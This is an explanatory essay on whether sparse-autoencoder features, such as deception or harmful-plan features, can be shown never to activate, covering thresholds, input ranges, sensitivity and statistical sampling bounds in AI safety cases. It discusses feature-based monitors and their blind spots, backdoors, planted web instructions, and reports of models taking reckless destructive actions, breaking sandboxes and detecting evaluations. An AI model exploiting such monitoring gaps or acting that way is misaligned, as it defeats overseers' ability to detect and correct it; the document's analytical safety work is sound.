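# Testing the claim that a neural network feature never activates

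## What it means to claim that a feature never activates

A large language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers, and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Interpretability researchers study the numbers in between. Many of them think that particular patterns in these numbers, called features, stand for particular properties, such as that the text mentions a bridge, that a piece of code has a bug, or that somebody is lying. Suppose that one feature stood for a plan to deceive the user. A developer who could show that this feature stays inactive on every input the model will meet would have strong evidence that the model is safe. The claim that a feature stays inactive on all these inputs is called an inactivity claim. In its strict form, it is false if even one input switches the feature on (an activating input), so testing a million inputs without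 finding one doesn't prove it.

### Features, activations and sparse autoencoders

At each token position, a layer of the model holds a vector h, which is a list of numbers. Researchers usually assume that a feature is a direction in the space of these vectors. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) also assumes that a model can represent more features than h has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another. If so, a single number in h reflects a mixture of features.

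A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It rewrites h as a sum of a few active features out of a large dictionary, in three steps:

- pre-activation of feature i: pᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ
- activation of feature i: fᵢ = max(0, pᵢ)
- reconstruction: ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here wᵢ, bᵢ, dᵢ and c are learned parameters, and dᵢ is the feature's direction. Training minimizes the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the activations that keeps most of them at zero.

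In a toy example, h has two dimensions and the dictionary has three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−0.6, 0.8). Each feature's w equals its direction, each b equals −0.5, and c equals zero.

| h at one token | A's activation | B's activation | C's pre-activation | C's activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

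For h = (3, 1), the reconstruction is (2.5, 0.5), which is close but not exact. If C is the feature of interest, its logged activation is zero for both (3, 1) and (2, 2), although C was within 0.1 of activating at (2, 2).

Real dictionaries are much bigger. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, so up to about a third of it lay outside the dictionary, and claims about dictionary features don't cover that part.

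A feature's label can also be wrong, so an inactive "deception" feature is evidence about deception only to the extent that its label is right. Researchers name a feature after the text that activates it most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that this gives a false sense of security, because the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature usually activates on input irrelevant to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues themselves caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different.

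### Features of concern in a safety case

Inactivity claims matter mostly as parts of a larger argument, such as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. In 2024 Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, a post by the researcher Roger Grosse on how one might make such an argument for a future, much more capable model. (ASL-4 is a level on Anthropic's scale of AI risk that the company had not yet defined.) Grosse imagines developers who cannot rule out that their model is able to cause a catastrophe, or that it is able to sabotage the tests meant to detect this danger, and his first sketch bases the argument for safety on the model's features.

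The imagined developers train dictionaries on every layer. They list human concepts that bear on sabotage, such as deception, secret agendas and malign plans, and look for matching features. A weaker model labels all the features, and the developers run further experiments to see which ones activate when somebody instructs or steers the stronger model to misbehave. People then sort the candidates by level of concern. Features of moderate concern, such as deception, can activate occasionally without much harm, so the developers only highlight them to the user. Features of high concern, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, should activate so rarely in benign use that a single activation justifies ending the session. If they activate more than a handful of times in deployment, the developers withdraw the model and return to a weaker one. The cut-off is a failsafe, and the developers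 intend it never to trigger.

That intention comes close to an inactivity claim, but a safety case also needs to show that harmful reasoning, if it occurred, would activate one of these features. Without that link, the features' inactivity means very little; with it, inactivity means that no harmful reasoning occurred. Most of the validation that Grosse describes is meant to support the link, including a ban on training the model against the features and contests in which some teams build misaligned models and others try to detect them. To check for inactivity, he relies on watching the features during use. That is reasonable for a monitor, which can respond when a feature activates, but a developer who wants to claim before release that the features will never activate needs much more than monitoring.

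All the evidence in Anthropic's sketch is hypothetical, and Grosse says that it assumes an optimistic view of how the experiments would turn out. He also writes that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". One of his objections is that a feature for the intent to carry out a harmful plan can be expected to activate when the model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. There may be no set of features that stays inactive in benign use and still detects real plotting. A rule that combines several features might do better. For example, it could ignore harmful intent whenever a feature for fictional characters is also active, but it might then miss real plotting written as a story.

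### Three claims behind the word "never"

"This feature never activates" can mean at least three things. To write them down, let X be the set of all token sequences that the model accepts, and let a(x) be the feature's highest activation at any position in the input x. The feature counts as active when a(x) ≥ τ, where τ is an activation threshold that the developers must choose. Let D be the target distribution, which is the stated population of inputs with their frequencies.

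The all-inputs claim is the strongest:

a(x) < τ for every x in X.

Any activating input refutes the claim that a feature never activates, even a string of gibberish that nobody would ever type. Nobody can confirm the claim by trying every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of just 20 tokens. A proof is possible in special cases. If no vector h is ever longer than R, then the pre-activation wᵢ · h + bᵢ cannot exceed R times the length of wᵢ, plus bᵢ, so the feature stays at zero if bᵢ is negative enough. But such a feature could not activate whatever the model was doing, so its inactivity carries no information about the model.

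The in-distribution claim covers only inputs that can occur:

a(x) < τ for every x with D(x) > 0.

To refute the in-distribution claim, a critic has to produce an activating input and show that it can occur under D. The developers may agree that the input activates the feature but deny that it can occur, and the dispute is then about what D contains. In practice, the in-distribution claim is often stronger than it looks. If D includes text that a language model samples without cutting off unlikely tokens, every sequence has a positive probability, however tiny, so the claim again covers all inputs.

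The rare-activation claim allows exceptions:

P(a(x) ≥ τ) ≤ ε, for x drawn from D.

To refute the claim that a feature activates with probability at most ε, a critic needs either a set of activating inputs whose probabilities add up to more than ε, or a random sample with more activations than would be plausible if the claim were true. A single activating input is enough only if its own probability is above ε. For example, if ε is 10⁻⁶ and the claim is true, a random sample of a million inputs would contain at most one activation on average. The chance of seeing ten or more would be at most about 1 in 9 million, so ten activations would be enough to reject the claim.

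The all-inputs claim implies the in-distribution claim, which implies the rare-activation claim for every ε. The reverse implications do not hold in general, but because text comes in discrete sequences, the rare-activation claim with ε = 0 is equivalent to the in-distribution claim for text.

Of the three claims, developers can realistically hope to support only the rare-activation claim, and its usefulness depends on how small ε is. Over N inputs, the expected number of activations is at most εN. If "more than a handful" in Grosse's withdrawal rule means more than five, and the model handles a billion inputs, then ε has to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹ or smaller for the model to stay in service. Tests before release use far fewer than a billion inputs. Anthropic made a similar point about behaviour in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the document on capabilities and safety published with the model).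 A model that inserted security holes into code rarely enough would probably get through testing, but would very likely do it at some point in deployment. Similarly, a feature that activates on one input in ten million has about a 1% chance of activating during a test of 100,000 inputs, but should activate about a hundred times in a billion.

### Why a learned feature normally has activating inputs

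An SAE learns from recorded examples of a model's activity, and a feature acquires a meaning only from examples that activate it. When an example's pre-activation is below zero, fᵢ is zero, so feature i adds nothing to the reconstruction or the penalty. A small change to wᵢ, bᵢ or dᵢ changes neither, so training doesn't adjust them for that example. If researchers can label a feature "planned deception" by looking at its examples, then some inputs activated it. The all-inputs claim is therefore false for the model and data behind the dictionary before any testing begins, unless τ is above every value in those examples.

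Templeton and colleagues called a feature "dead" if it did not activate over a sample of ten million tokens. Roughly 2% of features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, where they numbered almost 22 million. A developer could truthfully report that all of these features were inactive in the sample, but nobody would learn anything about safety, because there are no activating examples to show what the features represent. A dead feature may also activate on text outside the sample. If a feature activates at random on one token in a hundred million, it has about a 90% chance of appearing dead in a sample of ten million.

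The inactivity claim makes most sense when researchers find the feature in one setting and make the claim about another. For example, they might train the dictionary on a base model (the model before its developer trains it to act as a helpful assistant) and apply it to the finished one. The base model was trained on plenty of fiction and crime reporting, some of which activates a feature for malign plans. The claim is that nothing, or almost nothing, in the finished model's work activates it. Anthropic's sketch includes this option. Grosse notes that it works only in the optimistic scenario where features keep their meaning through the later training. If the direction for malign plans has changed, the old feature can stay inactive while the finished model represents such plans along a different direction.

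Other settings have problems too. Researchers can feed the model transcripts of bad behaviour that it did not write, but its internal activity may differ between reading about a plot and making one. They can prompt it to misbehave, but developers hope a safe model will refuse the worst requests, which are the ones that would activate the features of highest concern. They can also train a "model organism", a model deliberately trained to misbehave, but its features may not carry over to the original model. Features of moderate concern are easier to find because ordinary deployment includes bluffing games and stories with unreliable narrators.

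*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary published outside Anthropic of the company's methods for its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a case where the two settings are nearly the same. The SAE came from a snapshot of the model taken during its later training, and its features include some labeled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". If those labels are right, inputs that activate such features exist for a close relative of the released model. How often such inputs occur in use remains an open question, which concerns the rare-activation claim.

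A dictionary can also miss a feature altogether if the relevant inputs were too scarce in its training data. The hard case is a backdoor, a behaviour planted in training that appears only when a specific trigger is present. Anthropic's sketch proposes measuring how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor and how many repetitions an SAE needs to learn a feature, then training the dictionary on enough of the model's data to include that many repetitions. With invented numbers, if a backdoor takes 200 examples and a feature needs 50 repetitions, the dictionary must be trained on at least a quarter of the data. Grosse doubts that the real numbers would be so favourable, and lists missing features among the problems that seem hard to deal with.

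### How a developer words its findings

Recent reports from Anthropic draw on internal features but make more guarded claims than that a feature never activates. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 describes an open-ended investigation of Claude Opus 4.6, on which interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks, working partly by hand and partly with semi-automated tools. According to the model's system card, the methods included SAE features. Anthropic judged it "likely, though not certain" that such an investigation would have caught coherent misaligned goals that are active in a broad variety of contexts. It did not consider it likely that the investigation would catch context-dependent misalignment that was not active in the contexts the researchers studied.

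That statement is about search power, the probability that a search finds something if it is there. It concerns goals, names no feature, threshold, target distribution or ε, and puts no number on "likely". Anthropic expressly offers no assurance about the case that matters most to an inactivity claim, where a feature is inactive wherever anyone looked but active somewhere else. The passage supports none of the three claims, including the rare-activation claim. This level of caution seems right, given that the same report says interpretability cannot yet give a comprehensive account of a model's goals and reasoning.

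Claims of presence are much easier to make, because a few well-studied transcripts can support them. For example, Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. Experiments that suppress a feature give evidence of what it does, but leave open how often it would be active without interference. When Anthropic suppressed internal directions associated with Claude Opus 4.5's recognition that it was being tested, the model's behaviour got worse on some evaluations, though suppressing random directions sometimes changed the scores about as much.

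Anthropic's overall risk ratings draw on more than features. The February report put the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions at "very low but not negligible". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the alignment risk rating from very low to low, citing a run of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported in November that the rating was still low for the next release, and that interpretability was one line of evidence alongside training-time monitoring, transcript reviews and external tests. The new models also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The same difficulty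 applies to features, because the inputs that a model takes for a test may not be representative of the inputs that it doesn't.

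## Setting the activation threshold and the range of inputs

Before anyone can test an inactivity claim, the developers have to say how strong an activation must be to count and which inputs the claim covers. If they set the threshold high enough or the range of inputs narrow enough, a false claim can pass the test without any change to the model.

### What "inactive" means in different SAEs

The SAE in the previous section sets every negative pre-activation to zero and keeps the rest. Researchers call this rule ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. Later designs compute the same pre-activation, pᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ, but use other rules to decide which features are active:

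- ReLU: fᵢ = pᵢ if pᵢ > 0, otherwise 0
- JumpReLU: fᵢ = pᵢ if pᵢ > θᵢ, otherwise 0, where θᵢ is a positive cut-off that training sets separately for each feature
- TopK: fᵢ = pᵢ if pᵢ is among the k largest pre-activations at that token, otherwise 0

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues introduced the JumpReLU SAE in *Jumping Ahead* (2024). In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues write that ReLU SAEs now serve mainly as a baseline. They list JumpReLU dictionaries for Google's Gemma models and TopK dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B among the main public ones.

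The choice of rule can reverse the verdict on a token. Take the toy dictionary from the previous section, keep its parameters, and change only the activation rule:

| h at one token | Pre-activations of A, B, C | C under ReLU | C under JumpReLU (θ = 1) | C under TopK (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2) | 0, 1.5, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| (2, 3.5) | 1.5, 3, 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

C scores higher at the second token than at the first, but TopK makes it inactive there because A and B both score higher still. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) writes TopK as a cut-off equal to the kth largest score on that input. In the toy example, this cut-off is 0.8 at the first token and 1.5 at the second.

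In a TopK dictionary, a deception feature with a high pre-activation could still drop out of the top k if a text strongly activates many other features, which is a problem for a safety claim. A developer can avoid this by comparing the pre-activation with τ, whatever the feature's rank.

In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) apply the top-k rule to a whole batch of tokens during training, so whether a feature is active on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. After training, they replace this rule with one fixed cut-off for all features, which they estimate by averaging the smallest positive activation over many batches. A claim that a feature never activates should refer to the fixed cut-off, because otherwise the feature could count as active on an input in one batch and inactive on the same input in another. Gated SAEs use one score to decide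 whether a feature is active and another to set how strongly it activates, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that this is equivalent to JumpReLU when the two scores share weights.

### Why "exactly zero" is usually too strict

Because feature directions overlap, the presence of one feature can raise another's pre-activation. Suppose the direction wᵢ of a deception feature has an overlap of 0.1 with the direction of an unrelated legal-contract feature. When the contract feature is present at strength 20, it adds 2 to the deception feature's pre-activation. If bᵢ is −0.5 and nothing else contributes, the deception feature in a ReLU SAE has an activation of 1.5 on an ordinary contract.

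Lowering bᵢ would remove such false positives, but it would also reduce every genuine activation and make the reconstruction worse. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives an idealised example in which the cut-off with the best reconstruction makes the feature activate about half the time when the property is absent. JumpReLU was a response to this problem. It sets scores below θᵢ to zero and leaves higher ones unchanged. TopK also removes many weak activations. When Gao and colleagues used simple token patterns to predict a feature's activations, recall was over 1.5 times as high for TopK as for ReLU, with slightly lower precision. They take this as evidence that TopK features have fewer spurious activations.

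Stray activations may also partly explain why the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature so often activates on irrelevant text. If every positive value of a ReLU feature counts as active, text unrelated to deception will probably quickly refute the claim that the feature never activates.

The cut-off θᵢ in a JumpReLU SAE is a better starting point, but it has a different purpose from τ. Training moves θᵢ towards the level at which a feature's weakest activations improve the reconstruction just enough to justify the penalty for one more active feature. Deception need not become recognisable, or start to affect the model's behaviour, at that level. Still, for a feature of high concern in a JumpReLU dictionary, counting every nonzero activation is defensible if the developers can tolerate the false alarms.

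### Ways to choose τ

The easiest method is to set the threshold τ at a quantile of observed activations. The developers collect texts known to activate the feature, record the highest activation in each, and set τ at, say, the 10th percentile of those values. Similarly, they can set τ to a fraction of the peak activation. When Gao and colleagues looked for the shortest piece of text that still activated a feature, they required it to produce at least half of the original activation.

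The texts used to compute the quantile must not come from the target distribution D. If the developers set τ at the 99.9th percentile of activations on D, one input in a thousand exceeds it regardless of what the model does. Even with suitable texts, a quantile only describes how strong the activations on those texts are, so a collection full of extreme examples gives a high τ.

A second method bases τ on the concept the feature represents. Raters, either people or language models, read passages from every activation level, mixed in random order with passages on which the feature is inactive. They judge whether the concept is present in each passage. The developers then set τ at the lowest activation level where the raters recognise the concept in, for instance, 90% of passages.

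Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, provide some evidence on how well this could work. They recorded how strongly individual units activated on news stories about world affairs, sports, business and science. For some units the ranges for the different topics overlapped completely, and for others they were clearly separate. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means completely separate, the average was 0.37 for the neurons of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 0.71 for an SAE with about 65,000 features. From such data they calculate the probability that an activation of strength a belongs to concept c:

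P(c | a) = f(a | c) / Σ f(a | c′)

Here f(a | c) is the density of activations of strength a on texts about c, and the sum runs over all concepts, including c. Fereidouni and colleagues use this probability to suppress concepts selectively. A developer could also set τ at the activation strength where the probability reaches 90%.

The formula assumes that all concepts are equally common, so it can greatly overestimate P(c | a) for rare ones. Suppose there are only two classes, deceptive and ordinary text, and an activation of 3 is nine times as likely in deceptive text. If the classes are equally common, P(c | a) for deception is 90%. If only one text in 10,000 is deceptive, that probability falls to about 0.09%. A τ chosen on a balanced test set can therefore produce almost nothing but false alarms in use. Raters also judge only the text, and a feature for planned deception may be active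 while the text still looks innocent. A τ based on what raters recognise would therefore tend to be too high for such a feature.

The third method bases τ on the model's behaviour. In an ablation experiment, researchers set the feature to zero on inputs where it is active and check whether the model's output changes. They then sort the inputs by activation to find the lowest level at which removing the feature changes the output. In a steering experiment, they add increasing amounts of the feature's direction dᵢ to h and record the amount at which the behaviour appears. Ablation seems the better guide to τ because it starts from activations that really occurred. Anthropic's safety-case sketch warns that steering may create activity patterns so atypical that the model detects something unusual or behaves abnormally.

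Neither experiment is conclusive. Barez and colleagues point out that a concept may survive the ablation of its feature because other features also express it. The model would then behave the same with or without the feature, and an ablation-based τ would be too high. The developers also need examples of the harmful behaviour to test whether ablation stops it. The imagined developers in Anthropic's sketch have such examples because they built three misaligned models, and deactivating the features of concern prevented the harm in all three. That result would show that the features contribute to the harm, but not how strongly they must activate to cause it.

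For a safety claim, the most relevant activation level is the one that affects behaviour, and τ should be well below it to allow for error. Setting τ too low is safer than setting it too high, because a claim that holds at one τ also holds at every higher τ. However, a lower τ produces more harmless hits to examine.

### One set of data, five verdicts

Suppose a developer draws a million messages at random from D and records the feature's highest activation in each. The numbers below are invented. The rare-activation claim is that the feature activates on at most one message in 100,000, so ε = 10⁻⁵.

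| τ | Messages at or above τ | In-distribution claim | Rare-activation claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| any positive value | 4,120 | refuted | refuted |
| 1 | 310 | refuted | refuted |
| 2 | 24 | refuted | refuted |
| 4 | 2 | refuted | stands |
| 5 | 0 | stands | stands |

At τ = 2, the rare-activation claim allows ten hits on average, and the chance of 24 or more would be about 1 in 8,000. At τ = 4, the two hits are consistent with the rare-activation claim but refute the in-distribution claim, because both messages came from D. At τ = 5, the data refute neither claim. "Stands" means only that these data don't refute the claim.

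If the developer chooses τ after seeing the table, the in-distribution claim can't fail, because the developer can always set τ above the highest activation in a finite sample. A critic could likewise lower τ until stray activations count. Fixing τ before the search prevents both.

Finding no activations above τ is weak evidence that a feature never activates if the developer chose τ after seeing the results. Suppose the highest activation among N random inputs is 4.6, and the developer sets τ just above it. Before anyone draws them, the N inputs and one further random input are all equally likely to produce the highest activation, so the further input has a 1/(N + 1) chance of exceeding the other N, ignoring ties. If N is a million, a developer who always chose τ this way should expect about 1,000 activations in the next billion inputs.

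The claim must also specify the exact dictionary, because activation values have no fixed scale. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that shrinking the encoder's parameters and enlarging the decoder's to match makes every activation smaller but leaves the reconstruction and the number of active features unchanged. This rescaling could move an activation of 2 below τ without any change to the model. The feature may also be missing from a retrained dictionary. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an SAE's features reappear when researchers retrain it from a different random starting point.

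### When a feature misses the texts it should activate on

A higher τ removes false alarms, but it also makes the feature miss more texts that contain its concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features miss such texts even when any nonzero activation counts. They define sensitivity as the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to those known to activate it.

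For each feature, the researchers collected 15 short activating passages from two million tokens of text. They gave these to the language model GPT-4.1-mini, without a description of the feature, and asked for new passages with the same properties. Sensitivity was the share of ten new passages that activated the feature. They excluded features with fewer than 15 activating passages, and features that failed to activate on more than 10% of their own passages once these were trimmed to a few words on either side.

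The main test used a dictionary with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 features sampled, 2,061 passed the filters, and most of them scored well. But of the 1,347 whose activations an automated test rated highly interpretable, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of 0.2 or less. A clear label therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature activates whenever the label applies.

To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had written bad passages, human annotators blindly compared real activating passages with 62 generated passages that had failed to activate their feature. They rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the feature's known examples, against 83% of the real activating passages. Some failures may still be artefacts, since passages with very little text before the key word failed more often.

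Average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. Larger dictionaries also had lower sensitivity in all seven SAE designs that Tian and colleagues compared.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether features of TopK SAEs on the small language model GPT-2 stay active when the text is paraphrased. For features active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, sensitivity fell from 0.65 to 0.50 as k rose from 32 to 128. In the group of features nearest the cut-off, 94% of activations disappeared under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% in the group furthest from it. So competing features do switch others off in practice, even when the meaning of the text stays the same. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity rose when more features were active at once, which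 seems to conflict with this result. However, they averaged over all the features that passed their filters and used newly written texts, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

Another cause of misses is absorption, where a narrow feature activates in place of a broad one on some inputs. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that stays inactive on "short" because a feature for that word activates instead. A general deception feature could similarly stay inactive when a narrower feature for financial deception activates. One remedy is to make the claim about a group of related features and let a(x) be the highest activation among them.

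When a feature has low sensitivity, its inactivity is weaker evidence about the model. If a deception feature activates on only 20% of deceptive inputs, it could activate on one input in a million while deception occurs in one in 200,000. The developers should measure sensitivity at the τ they intend to use, since it can only fall as τ rises. The published sensitivities are probably too high for features of high concern, because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and tested texts that closely resemble known examples. A new kind of plot may not resemble those examples.

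### Specifying the range of inputs

The first choice is whether to count tokens, messages or whole conversations, because the same ε means very different things for each. SAEs produce an activation for every token. If a feature activates on one token in a million, the probability that it activates somewhere in a 500-token message is at most 0.05%, and for a 20,000-token conversation it is at most 2%. The true probabilities may be much lower, because activations tend to cluster. The conversation is the natural unit for a monitor that ends the session, like the one in Anthropic's sketch.

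The claim needs an explicit limit on context length, meaning how much text the model has in front of it, because a search that uses short texts offers little support for a claim about long conversations. Gao and colleagues trained their SAEs on contexts of only 64 tokens, while real conversations can be thousands of times longer. Context affects activations. In the million-feature dictionaries that Tian and colleagues tested, 79% of the features with enough examples failed the check on shortened passages. Anthropic's sketch also raises the concern that a model's internal representations might change over a long context, so that it could reason strategically in ways the learned features don't detect.

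The developers also need to say where the text can come from. In ordinary use, an input contains several kinds of text:

- the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that a developer or a business customer puts before the conversation
- the user's messages
- tool outputs, such as web pages, files and the results of running code
- the model's own earlier words

A claim tested with one system prompt may fail with another, so the range of inputs should either list the permitted prompts or include a realistic variety of them. It should also include tool outputs, because some web pages contain instructions that strangers have planted for AI systems. It should include text the model generates itself, because a plan to deceive may well form while the model is writing, and a search that only feeds the model finished texts would miss those activations.

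Hostile users are the hardest to include, because their inputs aren't random draws from D. Once somebody finds an activating input, they can post it online, and thousands of others can send it. If one message in 100,000 is a copy of that input, the feature activates on at least one message in 100,000, even if the input had practically no chance of occurring before. A rare-activation claim based on past traffic doesn't rule this out. The developers need a separate claim for hostile users, such as that nobody in a defined class of attackers, with a stated budget of attempts and level of access to the model, will find an activating input.

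### The objection from unlimited optimisation

Some critics doubt that it makes sense to look for a single bad input. They argue that enough optimisation of the input can make a language model produce almost any text, so finding a string that triggers bad behaviour is weak evidence about the model's character. The argument applies even more strongly to features, because a feature's activation is one number, and someone with access to the model's internals can calculate how to change the input to increase it. The claim that a feature never activates on any string is therefore hardly ever true if the feature can activate at all.

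The usual reply is to restrict the range of inputs. The developers could limit the claim to fluent text, which excludes the gibberish that optimisation often produces. They could also limit it to inputs that arise when nobody is trying to make the model misbehave. The second restriction is closer to what most people mean by a model's own tendencies, but it is hard to define, and the claim would no longer cover inputs from attackers.

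Users can paste gibberish into a chat window, so a test limited to fluent text covers a deployed system only if that system blocks gibberish. Many manipulative prompts are also fluent, so the limit would not exclude them. Another option is to count an activation only if the feature stays active as the model continues writing. This would exclude momentary activations but still count attacks that push the model into a lasting harmful state, which should count.

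### Which hits count as counterexamples

Even within a sensible range, some hits look harmless, such as Anthropic's example of a harmful-plan feature activating on fiction about Voldemort. If the developers decide case by case whether such a hit matters, they can explain away every one. They should therefore publish a rule before the search. A hit counts as a counterexample if:

1. the input lies within the stated range;
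2. the activation reaches τ in the named dictionary, and does so again when somebody else runs the same input;
3. no exception that the developers wrote down in advance applies.

An exception for fiction might require that the user asked for a story, that the feature reaches τ only on the words of the story, and that the model has no tools with which to act. Raters from outside the company should decide whether it applies, and doubtful hits should count. Under this rule, with a range limited to fluent text, some typical cases would come out as follows:

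| Hit | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The model writes a scene in which Voldemort plans a murder, and has no tools | Exception; the developers report it separately |
| The model writes a story about an AI that escapes, and runs commands to copy its own files | Counterexample |
| A web page with hidden instructions activates the feature during a search task | Counterexample, if the range includes tool outputs |
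| An optimised string of gibberish activates the feature | Outside the range, but it refutes the all-inputs claim |

With the exception, the claim becomes that the feature never activates outside requested fiction, and the safety case has to use this narrower wording. The exception also complicates monitoring. If users often ask for stories about villains, the feature activates too often in benign use to justify ending the session each time. The developers would then have to find a more specific feature or build the exception into the monitor as well.

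## Random sampling and what zero hits show

Once the developers have fixed τ and the range of inputs, the simplest test of an inactivity claim is to draw inputs at random from the target distribution D and count how many activate the feature. This test doesn't require knowing what the feature means or what might activate it. Zero hits put an upper limit on how often the feature activates, but for a large service that limit is usually too high to be reassuring.

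### How the test works

With the conversation as the unit, the test has five steps:

1. The developers write down the feature, the dictionary, τ, D and the number of conversations n.
2. They draw n conversations from D, each independently of the others.
3. They run the model on each conversation and compute the feature's activation at every token position.
4. They record a(x), the highest activation in the conversation.
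5. They count the conversations in which a(x) ≥ τ.

Testing one ReLU or JumpReLU feature adds little more than the product wᵢ · h at each token, so nearly all of the computation is in running the model. The same run can test many features.

The second step is the hardest before release, because nobody has used the model yet. Developers can take logged conversations with an older model and have the new one write its own replies, but the users' later messages respond to the older model's replies and may no longer make sense. If a language model plays the user instead, the sample comes from a distribution of simulated conversations, which may differ from D.

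### The rule of three

Suppose the feature activates on a fraction p of conversations in D. One random conversation fails to activate it with probability 1 − p, and n independent conversations all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a bound at 95% confidence, we find the p for which a result of zero hits would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

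The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one hit. The bound is 4.6/n for 99% confidence and 6.9/n for 99.9%.

If a million independent conversations produce no hits, p is at most about 3 in a million. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, that allows up to about 300 activations a day. The true number could be zero, but it could easily be 100, since a feature that activates on one conversation in a million has a 37% chance of producing no hits in a sample of a million.

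The bound holds only if the developers fix n in advance and report every sample they draw. If p is exactly 3/n, each sample has a 5% chance of containing no hits, so a developer who discards samples with hits and draws new ones has a better than even chance of getting one without hits within 14 attempts. Instead of discarding a sample with hits, the developer should report a higher bound, which is 4.7/n for one hit and 6.3/n for two. Testing many features also raises the bound. For 95% confidence that the bounds for 100 features all hold, each has to be 7.6/n.

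### How many samples a low rate needs

The table applies the rule of three to the same service of 100 million conversations a day.

| Bound at 95% confidence | Conversations needed, with no hits | Activations a day that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 1 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 0.1 |

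Three billion conversations is the service's entire traffic for a month, and at 5,000 tokens each, the model would have to process 15 trillion tokens. Showing that the feature stays within the limit of 5 in a billion, which the first section derived from Grosse's withdrawal rule, requires 600 million conversations without a hit. A monitor would process that many in the first six days after release, so the developer would not have this evidence when deciding whether to release the model.

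Such a test is also harder to pass than it looks from the table. If the feature activated on one conversation in a billion, a sample of three billion would contain at least one hit 95% of the time, and the developers would fail to establish their bound. For the same sample to have a 95% chance of no hits, the feature would have to activate on only about one conversation in 58 billion, which is far rarer than the bound of one in a billion.

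### The same problem in software reliability

Engineers face the same problem when they test aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) start from the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, for the probability that a program fails at least once in n inputs. Their example is a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testing one copy would take over a million years on average to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

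Testing still takes too long if programmers fix bugs as they find them. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which the failure rate of one program fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. By extrapolating the trend, they estimated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Later bugs take longer to find because testing finds the common ones first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

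Language models are easier to test than flight controls in one respect, because the requirement is per conversation and developers can run many conversations in parallel. A flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, so a requirement per flight becomes a much stricter requirement per input, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ in this example. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that can be tested fast. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Language model developers can likewise establish bounds that would take too long to test for a flight computer. But a popular service has far more conversations than an airline has flights, and at 100 million conversations a day, a bound of one in a million still allows 100 activations a day.

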